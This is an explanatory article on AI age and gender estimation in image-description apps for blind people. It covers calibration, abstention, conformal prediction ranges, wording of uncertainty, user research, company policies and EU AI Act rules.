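A developer can adjust an estimator's output without retraining it. For gender, calibration makes the scores match how often the labels are right. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw output *z* by a constant *T*:

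score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*/*T*))

The developer chooses the *T* that best fits a set of faces kept out of training. If *T* is 2, a raw output of 4 is divided by 2 and gives a score of 0.88 instead of 0.98. The label stays the same if the threshold is 0.5, so calibration corrects no errors, but it brings the scores closer to how often the labels are right.

Those scores can still be wrong for a group. Suppose 1,000 faces score 0.95, and the label is right for 97% of the 900 people in one group and 77% of the 100 in another. Overall, 95% of the labels are right, so the scores pass the test. But the error rate for the smaller group is 23%, rather than the 5% implied by the scores.

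If the software overestimates everyone's age, a developer can subtract a constant. It is harder to correct a bias towards middle age, which appeared in all of SwinAge's test collections. On one set of celebrity photos, SwinAge overestimated the ages of people under 20 by 5.8 years on average and underestimated those of people 60 and over by 8.8 years.

In the earlier example of a hard-to-read face, the network moved its estimate about a third of the way towards the average age. Moving it back would remove the systematic error for young and old people, but it would also enlarge the random errors, raising the typical error across all ages from 6.7 to 8.0 years.

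Subtracting a different constant for each ethnic group might work better in theory, but the app would have to guess the person's ethnicity, and a wrong guess would add another error.

### When the app declines to answer

Abstention means that the software gives no estimate when it is too unsure. Athar and colleagues measured a simple version. SwinAge decides whether someone is above or below an age limit, but leaves the case to a human if its estimate falls within a band around the limit. The table gives the share of each group that it placed on the wrong side:

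| People | Limit | Wrong without a band | Band | Wrong with the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 18 | 5.7% | ±1.8 years | 2.2% |
| 18 or over | 18 | 2.4% | ±1.8 years | 0.8% |
| Under 60 | 60 | 2.6% | ±6 years | 0.2% |
| 60 or over | 60 | 21.4% | ±6 years | 3.6% |

The researchers report that the band leaves only 1 to 9% of all photos undecided, but the share is higher for older people. Among people aged 60 or over, the share with a wrong answer fell by about 18 percentage points only because SwinAge no longer gave a decision in those cases. At least 18% of this age group therefore got no decision, twice the highest rate for photos as a whole. The software tends to underestimate older people's ages, which puts many of them in the band.

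According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), uncertainty tends to concentrate in groups that are scarce in the training data, so letting a model abstain when it is unsure can widen existing disparities. IBM's lower confidence scores for darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades* fit this pattern.

When software abstains from uncertain cases, the accuracy of its remaining answers can also become less equal across groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested abstention on five collections of photos, X-rays and text, and average accuracy rose in all five. In one text task, when the software answered only the half of the cases with the highest confidence scores, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst.

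In another task, judging hair colour in celebrity photos, letting the software abstain when it was unsure lowered accuracy for the worst-performing group. The software was most confident about many of the faces it got wrong, so abstaining removed correct answers and left those errors.

Jones and colleagues also found a remedy, a training method that concentrates on whichever group currently has the largest error. It made accuracy similar across groups before the model abstained on any cases, and abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. The method needs group labels during training but not when the software is in use, which would suit an app that shouldn't guess anyone's ethnicity.

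### A range instead of a number

An app can also answer every time and give a range of ages, narrow when the software is reliable and wide when it isn't. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and average out at zero. The standard deviation is then about 1.25 times the MAE, and 90% of errors lie within 1.645 standard deviations:

half-width of a 90% range ≈ 1.645 × 1.25 × MAE ≈ 2.06 × MAE

With an MAE of 3 years, the range is about plus or minus 6 years, so an estimate of 40 becomes "34 to 46". With an MAE of 6 years, the range is about plus or minus 12 years, and the same estimate becomes "28 to 52".

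Suppose the first estimator overestimates one group's ages by 5 years on average, with the same spread of errors around that average. The range of plus or minus 6 years then contains the true age for only about 62% of the group, and nearly all the others are younger than the bottom of the range.

An overall check could easily miss this. If the smaller group makes up a tenth of the test faces, a slightly wider range of plus or minus 6.7 years covers 90% of everyone tested, but only 67% of the smaller group, compared with 93% of the majority.

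Filming for longer could make the stated age range wrong more often for some people. Suppose averaging over more frames halved the spread of errors, and the developer halved the range to plus or minus 3 years. The range would still include the true age of 90% of people for whom the average error is zero, but of only about 16% of the group whose ages the software overestimates.

### Ranges from past errors

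Real errors don't follow a perfect bell curve. Conformal prediction avoids that assumption by setting the range from errors the estimator has already made. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. The developer trains the estimator and sets aside some faces with known ages that it has never processed, say 99.
2. The estimator gives an age for each, and the developer records the size of every error.
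3. The developer sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For *n* faces and 90% coverage, the one to use is number 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. Here that is the 90th.
4. If the 90th error is 7 years, the app adds and subtracts 7 years from every new estimate.

The guarantee holds because a new face's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ordered list, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th. This requires the new faces to come from the same population and be photographed in the same way, so a range set with office portraits isn't guaranteed to hold for photos taken in a dark café.

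If the network already produces a lower and an upper age, the developer can move both outward or inward by a constant found in the same way. *From Group-Differences to Single-Subject Probability* (2023) does this for ages estimated from brain data. *A practical artificial intelligence framework for legal age estimation* (2026) uses only the lower limit, for ages estimated from collarbone scans. At 90% coverage, its method gave one of 38 minors a minimum age above 18, but with so few minors the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13%.

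The 90% guarantee is an average over everyone, so coverage for a particular group can still be much lower. *With Malice Towards None* (2019) proposes repeating the calibration separately for each group, and *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends the idea to overlapping groups. In the example above, the group whose ages the software overestimates by 5 years would get a range of plus or minus 10 instead of 6. The group would then have 90% coverage, but its age estimates would be much vaguer, and the app would again have to work out who belongs to the group.

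Equal coverage may not lead to equal benefits. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, gave people sets of possible answers to help them with three classification tasks. When the sets had equal coverage for every group, the gains in accuracy were more unequal than with ordinary conformal sets. Groups that were harder to classify got larger sets, which helped people less. The researchers recommend aiming for sets of equal size instead. For age, though, equal widths would bring back the 62% problem unless the developer first removed the 5-year error.

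A network can also learn to vary the range from face to face. In *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation*, Foitos, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) trained networks on photos that had each been judged for age by about 38 people. The networks learned to predict how much people would disagree about a face, with a standard deviation of about 4.2 years on average, and also estimated the uncertainty from the model itself. In the example photos, the estimates for older faces were uncertain in both ways.

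These uncertainty estimates were less useful on unfamiliar photos. When the researchers tested two of their methods on UTKFace, the mean absolute error doubled from about 8 to 16 years, but the stated uncertainty rose only slightly. Foitos and colleagues take this as a sign that the uncertainty carries over to new data, but a user would see nearly the same range around an estimate that was, on average, twice as far off.

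### Turning the range into speech

"Between 34 and 46" takes longer to hear than "in their forties", and a user walking through a crowded room may not want it every time. "Probably in their thirties" is shorter, but the app should use it only when the numbers support it. The table assumes bell-curve errors that average zero and shows how often each phrase would be true:

| Estimate | MAE | "In their thirties" | "In their thirties or forties" |
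|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 3 years | 82% | 91% |
| 39 | 3 years | 60% | 99% |
| 35 | 6 years | 49% | 72% |
| 39 | 6 years | 44% | 81% |

A developer could allow "probably" only for probabilities above, say, 70%. The app would then use "probably in their thirties" for the first row and "in their thirties or forties" for the others. Ordinary code should choose the words, since a multimodal model can write "probably" without having calculated a probability.

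Any error specific to a group also affects how often the phrase "probably in their thirties" is right. If the software overestimates ages in someone's group by 5 years, an estimate of 35 suggests a true age of about 30, and the phrase would be right only half the time instead of 82%.

There is little evidence on how listeners interpret phrases such as "probably in their thirties". The Twitter caption experiment by MacLeod and colleagues compared ways of expressing doubt, but it measured trust in the caption, not the age that listeners pictured.

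Chen and colleagues built a prototype that has three multimodal models describe a picture three times each, then tells users where the nine descriptions agree and differ. It might report, for example, that the person is a woman in six descriptions and a man in three. In a study, 15 blind and low-vision people identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with this approach as with a single description, and 14 of them preferred hearing variations.

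Participants rated the descriptions as less reliable overall, which is an improvement only if they still trusted the correct parts. Six votes out of nine don't mean a 67% chance of being right, because models can share weaknesses.

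## Should these systems state age and gender at all?

Developers have to decide whether an app should describe a stranger's age and gender at all, even if they have trained the estimator well, added a range and worded the result carefully. The four main options are to report what a sighted person would see, describe visible features without naming a category, use words the described person has chosen, or let the user decide.

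Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, compared how Facebook and two American museums describe people in images for blind readers. They identified three separate reasons for doubt about such descriptions. The software may get the label wrong, the category may be something an image cannot show, and even a correct label may be irrelevant or intrusive. Better accuracy removes only the first doubt. For example, even if software detected wheelchairs almost perfectly, mentioning one would be essential in some pictures and would draw needless attention to a disability in others.

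### What blind people want to know

For *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020) interviewed 28 blind or low-vision people about images in seven settings: news sites, social networks, online shops, employers' websites, dating sites, office software and electronic publications. The title comes from a participant's joke that Facebook's bare lists of objects, such as "a person, shoes, a tree", left it unclear whether the person was wearing anything else.

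Participants wanted different details about the same photo depending on where they found it. They might want to know the setting if it was in a news story, and the person's race, apparent gender and attractiveness if it was on a dating site. One participant wanted to know the race and gender of a company's board members to judge whether the company valued a diverse workplace.

Microsoft's summary of the study lists gender as a wanted detail in five of the seven settings and hair colour in only one. Age isn't on the list. But a single participant's request was enough to put a detail on the list, so the list doesn't show how common each request was. Another limit is that the interviews were about images on a screen, where a mistake about gender won't lead the user to address someone wrongly in person.

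In *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 screen reader users who had personal reasons to care about wrong descriptions. Seventeen were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour, 11 were transgender or non-binary, and three were in both groups. Eleven of the 25 often wondered what other people looked like, and ten of those who wondered felt embarrassed to ask.

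Nineteen participants wanted to know about people's appearance when a conversation turned to race, gender or disability. Sophie, an Indian participant, did not know that a co-worker was Black until the co-worker mentioned it while complaining about unequal pay. Sophie thought the two of them might have talked about such things earlier if she had known.

Bennett and colleagues recruited through activist groups, so their participants were probably more comfortable talking about identity than most blind people. So their numbers are better evidence of which views exist than of how common those views are.

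### Report what a sighted person would see

The argument for stating age and gender is equal access. Sighted people get an impression of a stranger's age and gender at a glance, without asking permission, so an app that withholds this information leaves a blind person knowing less than sighted people do. Cooper Hewitt, the Smithsonian's design museum in New York, follows this principle in its guidelines for describing images, under which visible information "should be shared with those who cannot see it". Sina Bahram, an accessibility consultant who advised both museums, warns that avoiding difficult subjects leads to "implicit censorship".

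Blind users made the same argument about Be My AI in 2023. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces* reports that Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester, was disappointed when the app stopped giving him information about faces. He felt he should have the same access to that information as a sighted person. OpenAI was worried about privacy and about the model assessing people's gender or emotions.

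By September the app was rejecting every image that contained a face, according to Redmond, writing for the sight-loss organisation Vision Ireland. Angry users filled Facebook groups with complaints, and some blamed the app's maker. On September 18, Be My Eyes published a statement siding with the users and stressing that they were asking for basic descriptions of people, not identification. The app began describing faces again the next day. When Redmond asked the chief executive what had changed, he confirmed only that the feature was working.

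Redmond compares the dispute to a taxi driver objecting to a passenger's guide dog. Society has long accepted that the passenger's need comes first, but it hasn't decided whether a blind person's need for descriptions also outweighs a stranger's wish not to have software analyse their face. The comparison fits the objection to being analysed better than the objection to being described wrongly, because carrying a guide dog doesn't expose the driver to a false description.

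A spoken description built on a template such as "a woman in her forties" always puts gender and age first, whereas a sighted person may first notice someone's coat or smile. Several of Bennett and colleagues' participants feared that routine labels would give these traits more weight than they have for sighted people.

Even Cooper Hewitt limits its own principle, saying its writers should mention gender only where it is "clearly performed and/or verifiable" and otherwise write "person" and "they". It sets no such condition for age, but its suggested terms are broad: baby, toddler, child, youth, teen, young person, adult and older person. An app that used these terms would make fewer errors than one that named decades, because "adult" covers several decades, so an estimate can be off by years and still fall within it.

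### Describe what is visible and leave out the category

Of Bennett and colleagues' 25 participants, 24 preferred concrete visual details when the describer couldn't confirm how someone identifies. A description would then mention skin tone instead of race, and clothes and hairstyle instead of gender. According to Hanley and colleagues, this lets the described person keep the right to define their own identity, and the user can still draw conclusions, as sighted people do. Those conclusions also remain private, whereas a label on a public photo is visible to others.

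Facebook adopted a version of this policy when it began describing photos automatically in 2016. Annotators marked the most prominent things in a large sample of photos, and Facebook took the 200 most common. It then removed 103 of them, including words for gender, which it considered too personal and too dependent on culture to read from a photo. It also removed "young" as too vague, but kept "baby", "child", "beard" and "jewelry".

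Google made a similar change in February 2020, when its Cloud Vision service for developers began returning "person" instead of "man" or "woman". VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API* quotes Google's reason, that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance". This is too strong, since the test with Instagram photos showed that appearance is usually a good guide to gender, though not a conclusive one.

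Leaving out the category doesn't prevent errors, because the user may make the guess instead. Suppose 80% of the women and 10% of the men a user meets have long hair, and that the user meets equal numbers of each. If the app mentions only hair length and the user assumes that long hair means a woman and short hair a man, the user will be wrong about

(20% of women + 10% of men) / 2 = 15% of people

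A gender classifier with an error rate of 3% would mislead the user a fifth as often. More details would improve the user's guesses, and the user would at least know they were guesses. But all the errors would be about women with short hair and men with long hair.

The developer still decides what the user can infer. Hanley and colleagues point out that sighted people rely on many subtle cues, some of which they couldn't put into words, while software tends to report a few obvious ones. If a description contains only "person" and "red nail polish", the listener may read too much into the polish.

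Two of Bennett and colleagues' participants rejected this approach, arguing that if a sighted describer has made an assumption about someone's identity, the blind listener should hear it. Another participant, Hoang, wondered what "medium skin tone" means to someone who doesn't perceive colour. The same problem arises with age. "Grey hair" avoids calling anyone old, but it could describe a person of 35 or 85.

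### Use the words the person has chosen

All of Bennett and colleagues' participants wanted to be described in the words they use for themselves. Nine of the 11 transgender or non-binary participants said that other people's mistakes about their identity had affected them badly, as did four of the 17 people of colour. Participants thought that a describer who knows the person should ask them, and that using the gender on a social media profile was an acceptable substitute for asking.

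An app can follow this rule for people it recognises. With a friend's agreement, a user could store the friend's face, name and pronouns, and the app would announce "Sam" instead of estimating Sam's gender. By 2021, Facebook was naming people in its image descriptions if they had opted into face recognition. Hanley and colleagues suggest that it could also have used details from those people's profiles, such as the gender they had entered.

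The rule doesn't work well for strangers. To find out which words a passer-by prefers, an app would have to identify them, which intrudes on their privacy more than estimating their age does. Opting out raises the same problem. Twenty-four of the 25 participants thought people should be able to opt out of having AI analyse them for descriptions, but an app can't check a stranger against an opt-out list without first analysing their face.

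Hanley and colleagues also warn that people might feel pushed into face recognition to avoid being described wrongly. Some people also describe themselves differently to different audiences. Participants who hadn't disclosed their gender publicly wanted to choose who could read which description. With a single stored label, an employer could learn what someone had told only their friends.

### Let the user decide

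People want different details in different settings, so an app could describe age and gender only on request. Some participants in Bennett and colleagues' study proposed letting screen reader users adjust how much information they hear. Similarly, in 2021 Facebook let users expand a short description, because users wanted more detail about photos of friends and family than about other photos.

Users also hear fewer errors if the system waits for a request. At an error rate of 3%, a user who hears descriptions of about 20 people a day would hear about 18 wrong genders a month. Asking about only three people a day would reduce that to about three a month.

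A setting still needs a default, and many users will never change it, so the developer decides for them. Users also need to know how reliable an estimate is to choose sensibly. Facebook tried attaching a confidence level to every item in a description, but users found this "cumbersome and hard to interpret", and Facebook settled for beginning each description with "Image may contain". A short explanation when the user first turns on gender descriptions might work better than a confidence level every time, though none of these studies tested that.

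The main objection is that the user's choice affects other people. A user may accept a 3% error rate, but the people whose gender the app gets wrong had no part in that decision.

### An exception for blind users

Companies have more often made an exception for blind users than applied one rule to everyone. Microsoft withdrew age and gender estimates from its Face service because it feared that general access would expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services, but it kept them for Seeing AI, its app for blind users. The change applied to new customers from June 2022, and existing customers had until June 30, 2023 to stop using the estimates. All customers could still use head pose estimates without applying for access.

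Microsoft also withdrew its detection of hair, facial hair and make-up, which developers would need to describe visible features instead of gender. Microsoft therefore didn't treat visible features as a safe substitute.

OpenAI planned a similar exception. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) explains that the company had trained the model to refuse most requests about sensitive traits, such as age and race, but was designing a way for Be My Eyes to describe faces without naming anyone. The card leaves open whether models should infer gender at all and whether blind people should get special consideration.

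A year later, the company made a finer distinction for voices. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it trained the model to refuse to infer a speaker's gender identity, but to answer questions about accents with a hedge such as "they sound like they have a British accent". A similar rule for images would allow "looks about 40" but not claims about how someone identifies.

The exception makes sense if the main danger is misuse. A shop could use age estimates to turn customers away, while a blind person usually wants to know what others can already see. But the exception does not prevent errors. Some of Bennett and colleagues' participants argued that releasing a feature despite documented harm would imply that disabled people deserve lower standards. Six of the 25 participants favoured releasing AI descriptions of people's race, gender and disabilities, nine wanted companies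 to wait until they had dealt with the likely harms, and ten doubted that the technology was appropriate at all.

Several participants had already tried Seeing AI on themselves. One, who is neither a man nor a woman, had heard both "35-year-old woman" and "50-year-old man" and found this funny but frustrating. Another let her child's friends play with the age guesses, and they were delighted when the app guessed 16.

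Today's rules are less explicit. The refusals of 2023 no longer extend to all of OpenAI's models, since GPT-5.2 estimated ages when Ren and colleagues tested it in February 2026. It is unclear from Be My AI's help page whether the app may give an approximate age. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* reports that smart glasses from Envision and Meta can narrate a scene and identify specific faces. Neither company seems to have published a rule on strangers' age and gender, so wearers have to find out by asking.

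### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers systems that sort people into categories using biometric data, including data from images of their faces. Its *Recital 16* lists sex and age among these categories, along with hair and eye colour, so describing hair instead of gender doesn't necessarily avoid the law. The Act exempts systems that are a "purely ancillary feature" of another commercial service, but this exception may not apply to a description app, because describing people is part of the app's main purpose.

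Three sets of rules matter here:

| Rule | Does it cover age and gender? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on using biometric data to infer certain traits, such as race, religion or sexual orientation | No, neither is on the list | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for high-risk systems, including those that infer "sensitive or protected attributes" | Probably, since EU law prohibits discrimination by age and sex | December 2, 2027 |
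| Duty to inform people whom a system categorises | Yes, unless an exception applies | August 2, 2026 |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains the ban, and Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) reproduces the wording on high-risk systems. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new date.

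The duty to inform people falls on the "deployer", the person or organisation using the system. The Act's definition leaves out personal, non-professional use, so a blind person who uses an app privately in a café doesn't have to inform the people there. An employer that provides smart glasses for work might have to inform the people the glasses describe.

### Four hard cases

Here is what a user might hear in four situations under each answer, assuming the software makes no mistakes:

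| Situation | What a sighted person would see | Visible features only | The person's own words | The user decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lost child | "a girl of about five, crying" | "a small person in a red coat, crying" | nothing until the child speaks | an age, if the user asks |
| A stranger at the door | "a man in his forties with a parcel" | "a person with a beard, holding a parcel" | whatever the caller claims | age and gender, if the user asks |
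| A colleague the user knows | "a woman in her fifties" | "a person with short hair and a green jacket" | "Sam" | only the details the user has chosen |
| An old photograph | "two women and a man, all about 30" | "three people in long coats" | the caption, if there is one | more detail on request |

Describing a lost five-year-old as "a small person" leaves out the most important fact, that the person is a child. "Child" is an age category, but Facebook and both museums allow it, so even the policy of describing visible features needs some categories. An app should probably mention a child without being asked, since the user may not know a child is there. The child's gender is less urgent, and the user can ask the child's name.

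This works only if the software can recognise children, since describing the five-year-old as a grown woman would be worse than giving no age. For a 14-year-old, "a teenager or young adult" would be safer than a number, because age estimators sometimes put girls of that age in their twenties.

When a stranger comes to a blind user's door, the system should first describe visible features such as a uniform, a company logo or a parcel. These are more useful than age and gender, which don't show whether the caller is honest. But a sighted householder could later tell the police that the caller was a man of about 40, and a blind householder has the same interest in knowing this. The caller's own words are least useful here, since a dishonest caller can lie. The user should therefore be able to get an estimate of age and gender. The caller also has a weaker claim to go undescribed than a passer-by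 in the street, because the caller chose to come to the user's home.

When a user already knows the gender of a colleague, Sam, the app can't add anything useful by stating it, but it can get it wrong, possibly in every photo. If Sam has agreed to let the app store her face, her name is the best description. Otherwise, the user could turn off gender descriptions at work and still hear about a new haircut or a green jacket. If the app calls Sam "a man", the user should trust what Sam says about her gender over the app's label.

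When there is no one to ask about the people in a photograph, the first step is to look for a caption, a name or pronouns in the accompanying text. If there are none, how much to describe depends on the user's purpose. Hanley and colleagues mention an art exhibition that showed how Facebook's software described famous photographs. The software described a photograph of President Kennedy's car in Dallas, moments before his assassination, as "Ten people, car". Listing everyone's hair and clothes wouldn't have fixed that description, because the important facts were who was in the car and what was about to happen.

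For a photo of a company's board, however, apparent gender may be what the user wants to know. But small error rates add up in a group photo. If each person has an independent 3% chance of being misclassified, the chance of at least one mistake among nine directors is 24%, so "about a third appear to be women" would be safer than an exact count.

A mistake about a photo is less likely to embarrass someone face to face, but there is also no voice to correct it. The mistake can also defeat the purpose of the picture. Tracey, one of Bennett and colleagues' participants, imagined posting a photo partly to show people that they are trans, and the automatic description giving the wrong gender.
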